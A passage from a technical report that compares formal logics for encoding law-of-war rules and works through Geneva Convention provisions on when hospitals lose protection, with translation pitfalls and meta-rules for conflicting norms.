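| `action->${'air drop'[obj->?ep, location_descr->?place]}]` | The permitted action is to drop some object at some location |
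| `:-` | "If": the conclusion stands before this symbol and the conditions after it |
| `'Blue Falcon':'assault operation'[proceed->green],` | The operation has the go-ahead |
| `?ep:'equipment package',` | The object is a package of equipment |
| `in(?place,'map sector'(578306)).` | The location lies in one particular sector of the map |

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. The action is itself a formula, wrapped in `${ }`, so another rule could check whether this grantor has authority over this actor for this kind of action.

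The last condition restricts the drop to map sector 578306, which the English order doesn't mention, so the formula gives Maj. Kinjay a narrower permission than the order does. The restriction may come from another document.

Rulelog rests on the well-founded semantics, under which every statement is true, false or undefined. This makes a difference when two rules each depend on the failure of the other:

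```
take_north_road :- not take_south_road.
take_south_road :- not take_north_road.
```

The engine marks both as undefined and continues reasoning. Rulelog also has a feature called radial restraint, which limits the size of the expressions the engine reasons about and marks anything beyond that limit as undefined. DARPA names radial restraint as one way to keep computing time polynomial without giving up much expressiveness. A weapon that used Rulelog would have to treat an undefined answer as a no.

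### Answer set programming

Answer set programming starts from the same kind of rules but produces two answer sets, each a complete and consistent picture of the situation. The convoy takes the north road in one and the south road in the other. This is useful for planning because each answer set can represent a course of action.

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write norms as constraints that remove unacceptable answer sets. In their style r1 becomes:

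```
:- enemy_combatant(X), surrendered(X), not -attack(X).
```

Here `-attack(X)` means that an attack on X definitely does not happen, and `not` is negation as failure, as in the citizenship program. The line removes every answer set in which X is a surrendered enemy and the plan does not rule out an attack on X. The plans that remain satisfy the norm.

If someone has already broken a rule, a plain constraint would remove every answer set and leave no plan. Gupta and colleagues therefore let a named event switch a constraint off. In their longest example, John has to return a friend's car by noon with the battery charged. If the car is wrecked, John falls ill or he has no money, the program drops the duty he can no longer fulfil. They solve Chisholm's puzzle the same way. Once Jones has failed to visit his neighbours, the duty to visit lapses and only the follow-up duty still restricts the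 answer.

This gives a staff officer what he needs to choose the next step. It is less useful to an investigator, because the broken duty no longer appears as a duty in force, although the program can record the event that switched it off. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach by requiring derived obligations to be consistent with the facts, which would remove the duty to keep the mortar out as soon as the mortar is in. Gupta and colleagues point out another limit, that constraints only check and can't establish anything new, so a soldier who asks for a list of his duties gets a set of acceptable situations instead.

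When no plan satisfies every norm, a solver can look for the least bad one. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) gives each norm a weight and a level. The solver minimizes the total weight of violations at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn. If the law of war sits above reporting duties, no number of late reports can outweigh one attack on a prisoner. Within a level, though, the weights add up, so three small violations can count for more than one serious one.

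Deciding whether an answer set program has an answer set is NP-complete even without variables, so no known method is fast in every case. DARPA calls this approach less attractive than the well-founded semantics, but it lists three answer set systems (Potassco, DLV and s(CASP)) among the candidate toolsets. A team that chose one would have to restrict its programs to meet the polynomial-time requirement.

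### Ontologies and temporal logic

An ontology defines classes and the relations between them, for example that every field hospital is a medical unit and every medical unit is a protected object. Description logics are the usual languages for this, and constitutive rules fit them well. They can also carry norms. Furbach and colleagues translate standard deontic logic into a description logic called ALC, where each individual is a situation and a relation, here named `ideal`, leads to the ideal ones. For one person k, r1 becomes:

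```
EnemyCombatant_k ⊓ Surrendered_k  ⊑  ∀ideal.¬Attacked_k
```

The formula means that if k is an enemy combatant who has surrendered, nobody attacks k in any ideal situation. The engineer needs a separate formula for each person. The translation also inherits Chisholm's paradox, and ordinary description logic doesn't let a stronger rule trigger an exception.

Furbach and colleagues use the theorem prover Hyper to find contradictions and redundant norms in a code of conduct, and to test whether the code guarantees a given result. Their example has two hospital robots, one able to end a patient's life support and the other able to delay pain medication, and four possible codes. Hyper shows that forbidding only the delay does not guarantee the best outcome, because the first robot is still free to end life support. Only the code that restrains both robots guarantees it. The same test would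 work on draft rules of engagement. Reasoning in ALC is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means exponential time in the worst case, and general axioms about classes make it harder.

Temporal logic describes how things develop over time. Linear temporal logic has operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". With G for "always", r1 for the same person is:

```
G( enemy_combatant_k ∧ surrendered_k  →  ¬attack_k )
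```

Engineers already use such formulas to verify hardware and software, which makes the formulas an obvious candidate for checking a machine's behaviour. But the formula here only describes the histories in which nobody attacks k after his surrender. It contains no prohibition on attacking him.

Researchers disagree about whether temporal logic is enough to represent obligations. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) argues that it isn't, because translating "obligatory" as "always" turns "permitted" into "eventually". "Permitted p" means "not obligatory not p", and "not always not p" means "eventually p". A rule that permits a soldier to fire would therefore be translated as a prediction that the soldier will eventually fire. The temporal translations look natural because some obligations must be met throughout a period ("always") and others only once within it ("eventually").

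Governatori tests this on an invented privacy law. Collecting personal data is forbidden without a court order, but destroying the data unread excuses the offence. Collecting medical data is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal data. A company with no court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal data. It should be excused for collecting the personal data but liable for collecting the medical data. However, its conduct satisfies the formulas in the paper.

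Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, not the logic. Their three formulas classify every possible history as fully compliant, weakly compliant or violating, and they classify the company as a violator. They are right about what the logic can express. But their formulas forbid medical data whenever there is no court order. Where the formulas refer to a court order, the law refers to a permission, and Alechina and colleagues worked out by hand when that permission exists. This is easy to do for three clauses, but for the whole American manual the engine was supposed to do it.

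Temporal logic is therefore better suited to the output of a rule base than to the rule base itself. Checking one recorded history against a formula is quick, but deciding whether any history could satisfy a formula is PSPACE-complete. For norms that arise during an operation, *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) uses the situation calculus, a logic of actions and their effects. It lets obligations change from one situation to the next, which fits the way an order creates a duty.

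### Higher-order approaches

The choice of logic doesn't have to be final. With LogiKEY, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues, an engineer can experiment with different logics. The engineer defines the deontic operators in higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties and functions as well as individuals. For standard deontic logic, O p is true in a situation if p is true in every situation that is ideal relative to it. Assuming that every situation has at least one such ideal situation yields axiom D. Existing provers such as Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III can then do the reasoning.

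LogiKEY has three layers: the logic, the legal or ethical theory written in it, and the application. If tests on the hospital case expose Chisholm's paradox, the engineer can replace standard deontic logic with system E in the logic layer and run the tests again. Isabelle/HOL includes programs that search for counterexamples, and these help the engineer see why an expected conclusion doesn't follow.

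Higher-order logic has the drawback of being undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues report from case studies that this often doesn't hinder experiments, partly because many practical problems fall into decidable fragments. An occasional failure to answer is tolerable in a laboratory, but not in a machine that has to decide within a second.

Selmer Bringsjord's group uses its own language, the deontic cognitive event calculus. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) lists its operators for perception, knowledge, belief, communication, desire, intention and obligation. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) explains that K(a, t, φ) means agent a knows φ at time t. The obligation operator is dyadic to avoid the contradictions of the standard operator.

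These operators can represent what a soldier knows, which r1 leaves out. Whether a soldier is to blame for shooting a man who had surrendered depends on what the soldier knew at that moment, and K(a, t, surrendered(k)) can express this. However, the agents are idealized in that they know everything that follows from what they know, and *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) includes a rule that turns obligations into known intentions. These assumptions are reasonable for specifying a robot but don't describe tired soldiers well. The calculus contains first-order logic, so it is undecidable too.

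### What speaks for each choice

Defeasible deontic logic and Rulelog are the strongest candidates for the main rule base of a manual or a set of rules of engagement. Both handle exceptions directly and with a predictable amount of computation. Defeasible deontic logic is easier for a lawyer to read, but Rulelog is better for recording authority and has software that DARPA already considers a candidate. The other languages are more useful alongside these two, for the jobs in the table.

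| Language | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | Exceptions, priorities and violated duties are part of the logic; proofs resemble legal argument | Authority and time need extra predicates | Linear, once the rules have been copied for each individual |
| Rulelog (ErgoAI) | Records who permits what to whom; has open-source tools | Dense notation; some answers are "undefined" | Polynomial with radial restraint |
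| Answer set programming | Lists the acceptable courses of action; can rank violations | Violated duties drop out in the encoding of Gupta and colleagues | NP-complete for programs without variables or disjunction |
| Description-logic ontology | Good for definitions; finds contradictions and redundant norms | No exceptions | PSPACE-complete for ALC, more with general axioms |
| Linear temporal logic | Deadlines and sequences; quick checks of recorded behaviour | Doesn't derive duties or permissions | PSPACE-complete for deciding whether a formula can be true |
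| LogiKEY | Lets a team compare logics before committing to one | May give no answer | Undecidable in general |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Covers what agents know and intend, and when | Idealized agents | Undecidable in general |

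## Translating a passage into rules, step by step

The law on hospitals contains a prohibition, an exception and an exception to that exception, so it is a good test of defeasible deontic logic. Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention sets out when a civilian hospital loses its protection, and Article 21 of the First Convention does the same for an army's medical units. *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (Jourdan, 2026) notes that states regularly invoke misuse of health facilities to justify attacking them, and cites a count of 1,111 incidents of damage to such facilities in 2024.

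### Splitting the text into single norms

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) keeps the treaty texts online. Split into its parts, the ICRC's *Article 19* (1949) looks like this:

| Words of the article | What they contribute | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| "The protection to which civilian hospitals are entitled" | A reference back to Article 18, which grants the protection | General prohibition |
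| "shall not cease unless" | A link between the protection and what can end it | Superiority relation |
| "used to commit, outside their humanitarian duties, acts harmful to the enemy" | Misuse | Exception |
| "only after due warning has been given" | A warning | Exception to the exception |
| "in all appropriate cases, a reasonable time limit" | A deadline, though not in every case | Definition of an unheeded warning |
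| "after such warning has remained unheeded" | The misuse goes on after the warning | Definition of an unheeded warning |
| "shall not be considered to be acts harmful to the enemy" | Two things that are not misuse: nursing wounded soldiers, and keeping small arms taken from them | Constitutive rules |

The army version is reprinted in *The Four Geneva Conventions* on Scoop, a New Zealand news site. It covers "fixed establishments and mobile medical units" instead of the civilian hospitals in Article 19. The conditions for losing protection are the same, so one set of rules can cover both Conventions, with a source tag for each.

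### Choosing the predicates

Next comes the vocabulary. For each predicate, the knowledge engineer writes down what it means and who or what settles whether it is true.

| Predicate | Meaning | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| `medical_unit(x)` | x has the special protection of a medical unit | Rules |
| `act_at(x, a)` | Someone uses x to commit act a | Observation |
| `harmful(a)` | a harms the enemy | Rules |
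| `outside_duties(a)` | a is not part of the medical work | A person's judgement |
| `harmful_use(x)` | x is being misused | Rules |
| `warned_about(x, a)` | The attacker has given due warning about a | Records and judgement |
| `limit_passed(x, a)` | A reasonable time limit has run out | Records and judgement |
| `continues(a)` | a is still going on | Observation |
| `warning_unheeded(x)` | A due warning about x has had no effect | Rules |
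| `military_objective(x)` | x meets the legal test for a target | A commander's judgement |
| `under_fire_from(x)` | The unit asking the question is taking fire from x | Observation |
| `attack(x)` | The unit asking the question attacks x | The action in question |

Whether a warning was "due" and a time limit "reasonable" stays with a person, who enters the answer as a fact.

The acts have their own variable, a, because under Article 19 the same act must both harm the enemy and fall outside the hospital's humanitarian duties. Suppose that a hospital's scanners interfere with army radios, which is harmful but part of its medical work, and that a football club meets in its canteen, which is harmless but unrelated to medicine. If both predicates described the building, as in `harmful(x), outside_duties(x)`, both would be true, and the engine would wrongly infer that someone was misusing the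 hospital.

### Writing the constitutive rules

Article 19 does not define a medical unit. The usual definition comes from Additional Protocol I, and Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, explains it in a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. The place must serve medical purposes and either belong to a party to the conflict or have that party's recognition and authorization. Leaving aside a third, rarer category, that gives two rules:

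```
c1:  medical_purpose(x), belongs_to_party(x)     ⇒  medical_unit(x)
c2:  medical_purpose(x), authorized_by_party(x)  ⇒  medical_unit(x)
```

The first predicate requires the medical use to be exclusive, so a school that has become an emergency hospital qualifies only if it no longer holds classes. A flat where a doctor treats neighbours during street fighting doesn't qualify, because nobody has authorized it. The law still forbids attacking the flat because it is a civilian object, so the rule base needs a separate rule on civilian objects to protect it.

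The treaties don't define harmful acts either. They only give examples of what does not count. Chatham House describes harmful acts as any military use of the facility, such as firing from it, storing arms in it, sheltering able-bodied fighters or observing troops. A few of these are enough for the example:

```
c3:  act_at(x, a), harmful(a), outside_duties(a)     ⇒  harmful_use(x)
c4:  firing_on_enemy(a)                              ⇒  harmful(a)
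c5:  storing_weapons(a)                              ⇒  harmful(a)
c6:  storing_weapons(a), small_arms_of_patients(a)   ⇒  ¬harmful(a)
c7:  able_bodied_fighters_inside(a)                  ⇒  harmful(a)
c8:  able_bodied_fighters_inside(a), temporary(a)    ⇝  ¬harmful(a)

c6 > c5
```

Rule c6 comes from the second paragraph of Article 19, on rifles that staff have taken from patients and not yet handed over. Rule c8 comes from the U.S. Army and Marine Corps handbook, under which the temporary presence of combatants, for example to visit the wounded or escort a prisoner, "does not automatically constitute" a harmful act. Because of the word "automatically", the reader can't infer misuse from a visit, but can't assume that every visit is harmless either. A defeater, written here with a wavy arrow, has the same effect because it blocks c7 without establishing the opposite.

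The last two definitions concern the warning:

```
c9:   medical_unit(x)                                      ⇒  ¬warning_unheeded(x)
c10:  warned_about(x, a), limit_passed(x, a), continues(a)  ⇒  warning_unheeded(x)

c10 > c9
```

The other rules won't work without rule c9, even though it looks redundant. In this logic, a premise that begins with ¬ holds only if the engine can prove it, and the absence of a fact is not proof. Rule c9 supplies the proof by assuming that no warning has gone unheeded until someone shows otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the attacker. The assumption will usually be true, since Chatham House had extreme difficulty finding warnings in recent conflicts. A further rule would cover emergencies in which no time limit is appropriate.

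The warning has to be about a particular act, because a general complaint about "military operations" in the hospital gives its managers nothing to investigate. Chatham House gives the example of many wounded fighters arriving at once, whose phones can look to an enemy like a communications unit. A specific warning would give the managers a chance to explain this.

### Writing the prohibition and its exceptions

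The general prohibition is short:

```
r9:   medical_unit(x)  ⇒  [F] attack(x)
```

The exception is harder to translate. Protection "shall not cease unless" there is misuse, so misuse is a necessary condition for losing it. The next sentence adds a second necessary condition, an unheeded warning. Neither sentence establishes that the two conditions together are sufficient, and neither contains a permission to attack. An engineer who writes `[P] attack(x)` is therefore drawing a legal conclusion, which a lawyer should confirm.

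Jourdan argues that the conclusion needs one more condition. A hospital has two layers of protection, the special one for medical units and the general one for civilian objects, and an attacker has to show that both are gone. The general protection ends only when the hospital becomes a military objective, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The exception then becomes:

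```
r10:  medical_unit(x), harmful_use(x), military_objective(x)  ⇒  [P] attack(x)
```

Not everyone thinks the third premise makes a difference. A 1987 ICRC commentary said that misuse by itself turns a medical unit into a military objective, and one from 2016 said it was hard to imagine a case where it wouldn't. But Chatham House describes one in which fighters in a tunnel under a hospital tap its electricity. This harms the enemy, but it probably doesn't turn any part of the hospital into a lawful target. Keeping the premise also seems safer, because it can only narrow the permission.

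The exception to the exception restores the prohibition as long as no warning has gone unheeded:

```
r11:  medical_unit(x), harmful_use(x), ¬warning_unheeded(x)  ⇒  [F] attack(x)
```

That covers the two Conventions. The American rules add something for troops under fire. According to the U.S. Army and Marine Corps, who cite section 7.10.3.2 of the Defense Department's manual, the duty to warn does not prohibit individuals or units from exercising their right of self-defence. Because the passage refers to a right, the engineer can write it as a permission:

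```
r12:  medical_unit(x), under_fire_from(x)  ⇒  [P] attack(x)
```

This rule needs its own source tag because only some military manuals waive the duty to warn for troops returning fire. The treaties state the duty in absolute terms, as Chatham House points out. On the stricter reading, even the crew of an ambulance being used in an attack should get a warning, with a minimal time limit. Someone should also check r12 against the current edition of the American manual.

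The superiority relation has four entries:

```
r10 > r9,   r11 > r10,   r12 > r11,   r12 > r9
```

The engineer has to list r12 > r9 separately because the engine doesn't infer new pairs from the ones it is given.

### Running the rules

Let h be a civilian hospital that the government has authorized. The facts `medical_purpose(h)` and `authorized_by_party(h)` imply `medical_unit(h)` by rule c2. Both facts hold in every case.

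If there is no misuse, r9 supports the prohibition. Rules r10 and r12 oppose it, but the facts don't satisfy their premises, so the engine discards them and derives `[F] attack(h)`.

In the next case, soldiers have stored mortar shells in the basement and nobody has warned the hospital. The new facts are:

```
act_at(h, a1)
storing_weapons(a1)
outside_duties(a1)
military_objective(h)
```

1. Rule c5 makes the storage harmful. Rule c6 opposes it, but mortar shells are not patients' small arms, so the engine discards c6.
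2. Rule c3 derives `harmful_use(h)`.
3. Rule c9 derives `¬warning_unheeded(h)`, because c10 has no warning to work with.
4. Rule r11 now applies and supports the prohibition.
5. Rule r10 also applies and opposes it, but r11 > r10. Rule r12 doesn't apply.

The engine derives `[F] attack(h)`. Suppose the attacker then gives due warning, the time limit passes, and the shells have not been moved. Now c10 defeats c9, and r11 no longer applies because one of its premises is missing. The remaining conflict is between r9 and r10, and since r10 > r9, the engine derives `[P] attack(h)`.

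In the last case, a machine gun on the hospital's second floor opens fire on a platoon, and the hospital has again received no warning. The facts now describe an act a2, with `firing_on_enemy(a2)` replacing the fact about stored weapons, and also include `under_fire_from(h)`.

1. Rules c4 and c3 derive `harmful_use(h)`.
2. Rule r12 supports permission to attack.
3. Rules r9 and r11 both apply and oppose it. Rule r12 is stronger than either.

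The answer is `[P] attack(h)`. An engine that loaded only the rules with a treaty tag would leave out r12. Rule r11 would then defeat r10, and the platoon would have to warn the hospital before firing back.

### Removing one line

If we delete the priority r11 > r10 and rerun the mortar shells case without a warning, r10 and r11 block each other, just as r1 and r3 did without r1 > r3, and the engine derives neither conclusion. The hospital is then no longer protected from an attack without warning, even though every rule is still present and correct.

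The table shows the effect of deleting each entry in turn. "None" means that the engine derives neither a prohibition nor a permission.

| Deleted entry | No misuse | Shells, no warning | Shells, warning unheeded | Fire from the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [F] | [F] | [P] | [P] |
| r10 > r9 | [F] | [F] | None | [P] |
| r11 > r10 | [F] | None | [P] | [P] |
| r12 > r11 | [F] | [F] | [P] | None |
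| r12 > r9 | [F] | [F] | [P] | [P] |

No deletion changes more than one answer, so a team that tried only the case without misuse would miss every deletion. The last deletion changes nothing in the table, because r10 also defeats r9 when the hospital is a military objective. That deletion matters if the platoon comes under fire before anyone has entered that fact, because r10 then doesn't apply, and without r12 > r9 the platoon gets no answer.

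### Common translation faults

Horner and colleagues found several of the following mistakes in rules that language models had written from the telecommunications code. Human engineers can make them too.

The word "and" can mean two different things within one definition. In the law of war, "the wounded and sick" includes anyone who is wounded or sick. But as Gillard explains, such a person has to meet two conditions together, needing medical care and refraining from hostile acts:

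```
correct:   needs_care(p), refrains_from_hostility(p)  ⇒  wounded_or_sick(p)

wrong:     needs_care(p)                              ⇒  wounded_or_sick(p)
           refrains_from_hostility(p)                 ⇒  wounded_or_sick(p)
```

The wrong version turns "and" into "or", so it protects both a wounded sniper who is still shooting and a healthy soldier asleep in barracks. A careless engineer may make the opposite mistake with a list, translating "hospitals and ambulances must not be attacked" as `hospital(x), ambulance(x) ⇒ [F] attack(x)`, which protects only things that are both a hospital and an ambulance. Horner and colleagues saw models make this second mistake, joining conditions with "and" where the law had "or".

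It is often unclear how much of a sentence "unless" applies to. One example is the order "Do not enter the hospital or fire on it unless fired upon." If "unless" applies to both prohibitions, soldiers who come under fire may enter the building as well as shoot back. If it applies only to the second, they may shoot back but must stay outside. The grammar allows both readings, so the engineer has to ask whoever issued the order.

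Cross-references tempt people to write a predicate that leads nowhere. The First Convention protects medical transports "in the same way as mobile medical units". The predicate `protected_like_mobile_unit(x)` would be accurate, but no other rule uses it, so an ambulance would get no protection. This version does the job:

```
c11:  medical_transport(x)  ⇒  medical_unit(x)
```

Now r9 to r12 apply to ambulances as well. Names can also make a reference unclear. One model produced `compliedWithClauseC(X)`, and Horner and colleagues objected that a reader couldn't tell which clause C it referred to.

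Some conditions matter even though the sentence being translated doesn't state them. The American handbook explains that respect for medical units means not "knowingly" attacking them, but Article 19 doesn't contain that word. A planner can leave the condition out because the plan should avoid the hospital in any case, but an investigator needs it, and expressing it requires something like the knowledge operator K from the deontic cognitive event calculus.

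Sometimes a formalization omits a whole rule. In an example from Horner and colleagues, the rules permit a company to close a customer's complaint in four situations but leave out the general prohibition on closing it. The same mistake here would be to write r10 and r12 but forget r9.

Extra conditions do harm too. In another of their examples, the general prohibition listed the absence of every exception among its premises. For hospitals, that would look like this:

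```
medical_unit(x), ¬harmful_use(x)  ⇒  [F] attack(x)
```

The extra premise would protect a hospital only if someone can prove that there is no misuse, so a hospital about which the attacker knows nothing would lose its protection. Rule r9 doesn't need this premise, because r10 already deals with misuse. Adding `has_patients(x)` would also be a mistake, because the U.S. Army and Marine Corps state that a medical unit has protection even before its first patient arrives.

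Using two names for one predicate is an easy mistake to miss and can be more dangerous than leaving out a priority. Differences between the sources make it more likely, since the treaties use "medical units" where Chatham House uses "medical facilities". Suppose a second engineer writes r11 with `harmful_act(x)` where everyone else has `harmful_use(x)`. No rule derives `harmful_act(x)`, so r11 never applies. With the mortar shells in the basement and no warning given, r10 then defeats r9 unopposed, and the engine derives an explicit permission to attack. A simple program can catch this by listing every premise that is neither the conclusion of a rule nor on the agreed list of facts.

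A predicate that combines several ideas is hard to reuse. Horner and colleagues told their models to write `complaint(X), urgent(X)` instead of `urgentComplaint(X)`, so that other rules could use each part separately. Rules r9 to r12 are too coarse in another way, because x stands for the whole hospital. According to Chatham House, only the part of the hospital where the military activity takes place becomes a military objective. If the shells are in the east wing, r10 should permit an attack on the east wing at most.

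`warning_unheeded(x)` has the same problem, because it doesn't record what the warning was about. If the hospital ignores a warning about observers on the roof, r11 also stops applying to the shells in the basement, although nobody has mentioned them. `attack(x)` covers both a burst of rifle fire at one window and a large bomb, so r12 permits far more than self-defence requires. A practical version would add variables for the part of the building, the act and the kind of force.

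"May" is also ambiguous in the American handbook's passage on hospitals. Medical personnel "may be armed", which is a permission, but medical units that commit harmful acts "may forfeit" their protection, which is a possible legal consequence. Article 19 uses "may" in the second sense in "may, however, cease only after" a warning, where the important word is "only". Even a real permission can be mistranslated. With one early prompt, a model turned permission to close a complaint, once the customer consents, into an obligation to close it.

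### Permission and the absence of a prohibition

In the tapped-electricity case, what the attacker may do depends on two kinds of permission. Suppose the attacker has warned the hospital, but the fighters in the tunnel keep using its power. The hospital has lost its special protection, but it isn't a military objective, so r10 doesn't apply and r9 still forbids attacking it.

*Protection of medical units during armed conflict*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that the duty to respect medical units prohibits interfering with them as well as attacking them. Jourdan concludes that the loss of special protection lifts the ban on interference. The attacker can then search the building, seize stored equipment or take control of the site, as long as the measures are non-violent, effective and proportionate to the misuse. The attacker must still respect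 the patients and the uninvolved staff.

The treaties don't give the attacker a right to search the hospital. They only stop forbidding it, so a defeater is the closest translation:

```
r13:  medical_unit(x)                                        ⇒  [F] interfere(x)
r14:  medical_unit(x), harmful_use(x), warning_unheeded(x)   ⇝  [P] interfere(x)
```

In the tunnel case, r14 blocks r13, and the engine derives neither a prohibition nor a permission. In Governatori and colleagues' terms, interfering is weakly but not strongly permitted. A lawyer might call the permission implicit.

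An implicit permission is only as reliable as the rule base is complete. If the team forgot the rule on civilian objects, the engine would find no rule against bombing the flat where the doctor treats the neighbours. Its output would look the same as for the hospital search, where the law has actually lifted a prohibition. When the engine advises a person, it should therefore report "no rule found against this" separately from "permitted", and cite r14 where a defeater is the reason.

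A defeater can also block rules that engineers didn't intend it to block. Chatham House suggests that armed forces consider requiring higher-level authorization before troops enter a hospital to make arrests. Suppose a team adds a broader order forbidding any interference that a senior commander hasn't approved. Rule r14 would block both r13 and this new prohibition, unless the team ranks the prohibition above r14.

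An explicit permission isn't final either. Rules r10 and r12 settle only whether the hospital's protected status stands in the way. Proportionality still applies, and an attack on one wing can harm patients in the others and leave a district without medical care for months. The rule base needs another prohibition that outranks both permissions:

```
r15:  excessive_civilian_harm(x)  ⇒  [F] attack(x)

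r15 > r10,   r15 > r12
```

With r15, the engine can withdraw the permission to attack the shells in the basement even after a warning has been ignored, but only once somebody has decided that the expected harm is excessive.

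## Deciding which duty prevails when rules conflict

The rules on attacking hospitals began with four priorities, and the knowledge engineer wrote each one by hand. That is manageable for one article of a treaty. A rule base that also holds a manual and rules of engagement has far more pairs of conflicting rules, so the engineer needs general principles for deciding which rule in each pair prevails.

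### Where the conflicts are

Some conflicts arise within one document. The American law-of-war manual lets subordinates presume that their orders are lawful, but it also requires them to refuse clearly illegal orders to commit violations. In simplified form:

```
r16:  ordered(s, a)                       ⇒  [O] do(s, a)
r17:  ordered(s, a), clearly_illegal(a)   ⇒  [F] do(s, a)

r17 > r16
```

If a sergeant orders a private to shoot a prisoner, r17 defeats r16 and the private must refuse. An engine can derive that an act is forbidden, but the word "clearly" makes r17 also depend on how obvious this is to the person who receives the order. Suppose headquarters orders a gun crew to shell a map square, and only headquarters knows it contains a hospital. Rule r9 forbids the shelling, but r17 doesn't apply to the crew. Without "clearly", r17 would require the crew to refuse an order that they had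 no way of knowing was unlawful.

Other conflicts arise between documents. A mission's rules of engagement might forbid opening fire in a town, while the American standing rules provide that unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units:

```
r18:  in_town(x)           ⇒  [F] attack(x)     (mission rules)
r19:  under_fire_from(x)   ⇒  [P] attack(x)     (standing rules)

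r19 > r18
```

Rules can also conflict within a coalition, because allies may be bound by different treaties. The Convention on Cluster Munitions binds Britain but not the United States. One rule base can hold both countries' rules as long as each rule specifies whom it binds. A conflict arises when an American colonel commanding a joint force orders a British gun crew to fire cluster shells. The order is unlawful for the British crew, though it could be lawful for an American one, so the engine has to check who received it. DARPA lists handling differences in legal and command authority between allies as a possible use of automated deontic reasoning.

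In a true dilemma, every option breaches a duty. Suppose mortars are firing on a platoon from a walled compound where families may be living. A drone that could look inside is twenty minutes away. The commander has a duty to protect the platoon and a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target:

```
r20:  platoon_under_fire(c)   ⇒  [O] silence_mortars_now(c)
r21:  planning_attack(c)      ⇒  [O] verify_target_first(c)
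```

A lawyer may decide that waiting twenty minutes under fire isn't feasible, in which case the second duty doesn't require it. If the wait is feasible, both duties apply and the commander can't fulfil them both. Ranking the duties could determine which one he should breach, but he would still be breaching a duty.

An engine can easily miss this conflict. *Representation results for defeasible logic* explains that two rules compete only if one conclusion is the negation of the other. The conclusions of r20 and r21 don't negate each other, so the engine derives both duties and reports no conflict, and adding the priority r21 > r20 changes nothing. For the engine to detect the dilemma, the engineer has to add a rule that verifying first means not firing now. Alternatively, an answer set program can test each course of action and find that none satisfies both norms.

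### The legal maxims as meta-rules

Lawyers have long used three maxims for conflicts between norms. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, list them under their Latin names. *Lex superior* prefers the norm from the higher source, *lex specialis* the more specific norm, and *lex posterior* the later one. Each can be written as a meta-rule, a rule about rules, whose conclusion is a priority:

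```
m1:  conflict(r, s), higher_source(r, s)   ⇒  r > s
m2:  conflict(r, s), more_specific(r, s)   ⇒  r > s
m3:  conflict(r, s), later(r, s)           ⇒  r > s
```

The source tags record each rule's authority and date, which is most of the information m1 and m3 require. The engineer only has to add a ranking of the authorities. For m2, the engine can compare the rules themselves. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) notes that specificity, unlike other preferences, can be derived from the rules without extra information. In *Modeling conflicts between legal rules*, Zurek counts one rule as more specific than another if it has all of the other's conditions and at least one more. A rule that lets emergency vehicles into a park is therefore more specific than one that keeps all vehicles out.

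The test works well on the rules about surrender. Rule r1 adds `surrendered(x)` to the conditions of r3, and r4 adds `hostile_act(x)` to those of r1, so m2 generates exactly the two priorities that the engineer wrote by hand. It does worse on the rules about hospitals. The table compares the four original priorities with the output of each meta-rule, treating r9 to r11 as rules from the 1949 Conventions and r12 as a rule from the American manual.

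| Written by hand | m1, higher source | m2, more specific | m3, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| r10 > r9 | No result | Same | No result |
| r11 > r10 | No result | No result | No result |
| r12 > r11 | Reversed | No result | Same |
| r12 > r9 | Reversed | Same | Same |

The priority r11 > r10, which protects a hospital from attack without warning, comes from the treaty's wording rather than from any of the maxims. Under the treaty, protection may cease "only after" a warning. Drafters often use such phrases to rank provisions, and *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) builds its method around two of them, "subject to" and "despite". The rule base therefore needs a fourth meta-rule for priorities stated in the text, and someone has to read the text to find them.

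The two reversed entries have a different cause. A treaty ranks above a department's manual, so under m1 the duty to warn defeats r12, and a platoon under fire from a hospital would have to warn the hospital before shooting back. The Department of Defense reads the treaty as leaving self-defence intact and doesn't claim that its manual overrides the treaty. For American users, the tag on r12 should therefore mark it as an interpretation of the treaty, with the same rank as the treaty. A government that reads the duty to warn as absolute would keep the output of m1.

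Permissions cause a worse problem for m1. Rule r3, from the law of war, permits attacks on enemy combatants, and r18, from the mission's rules of engagement, forbids attacks in the town. The law of war is the higher source, so m1 generates r3 > r18 and soldiers may open fire in the town. In the same way, m1 would override every rule of engagement that restricts what the law of war permits. But r3 only means that the law of war doesn't forbid these attacks, so commanders can still forbid them. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, observe that explicit permissions usually serve to defeat existing obligations and prevent future ones. The right of self-defence in r19 does this, but r3 does not. The engineer has to label the permissions that a lower authority may restrict and exclude them from m1.

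Few existing systems handle all three maxims. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of software that checks whether companies follow regulations, found only two studies that considered the timing of laws. A military system would almost certainly need to consider timing, because commanders often amend their orders.

### When two maxims disagree

Governatori and colleagues describe a case about joining the Italian Army. Charlie, the immigrant son of an Italian, applies under Law 91 of 1992. The army rejects him on the basis of Article 51 of the Constitution. Charlie's lawyer, Bob, replies that the 1992 law explicitly covers foreigners who want to enlist in order to obtain citizenship. Nobody disputes the facts or what either norm means. A simplified encoding is:

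```
r22:  applicant(x), foreigner(x)                         ⇒  [F] admit(x)     (Article 51)
r23:  applicant(x), foreigner(x), seeks_citizenship(x)   ⇒  [P] admit(x)     (Law 91)
```

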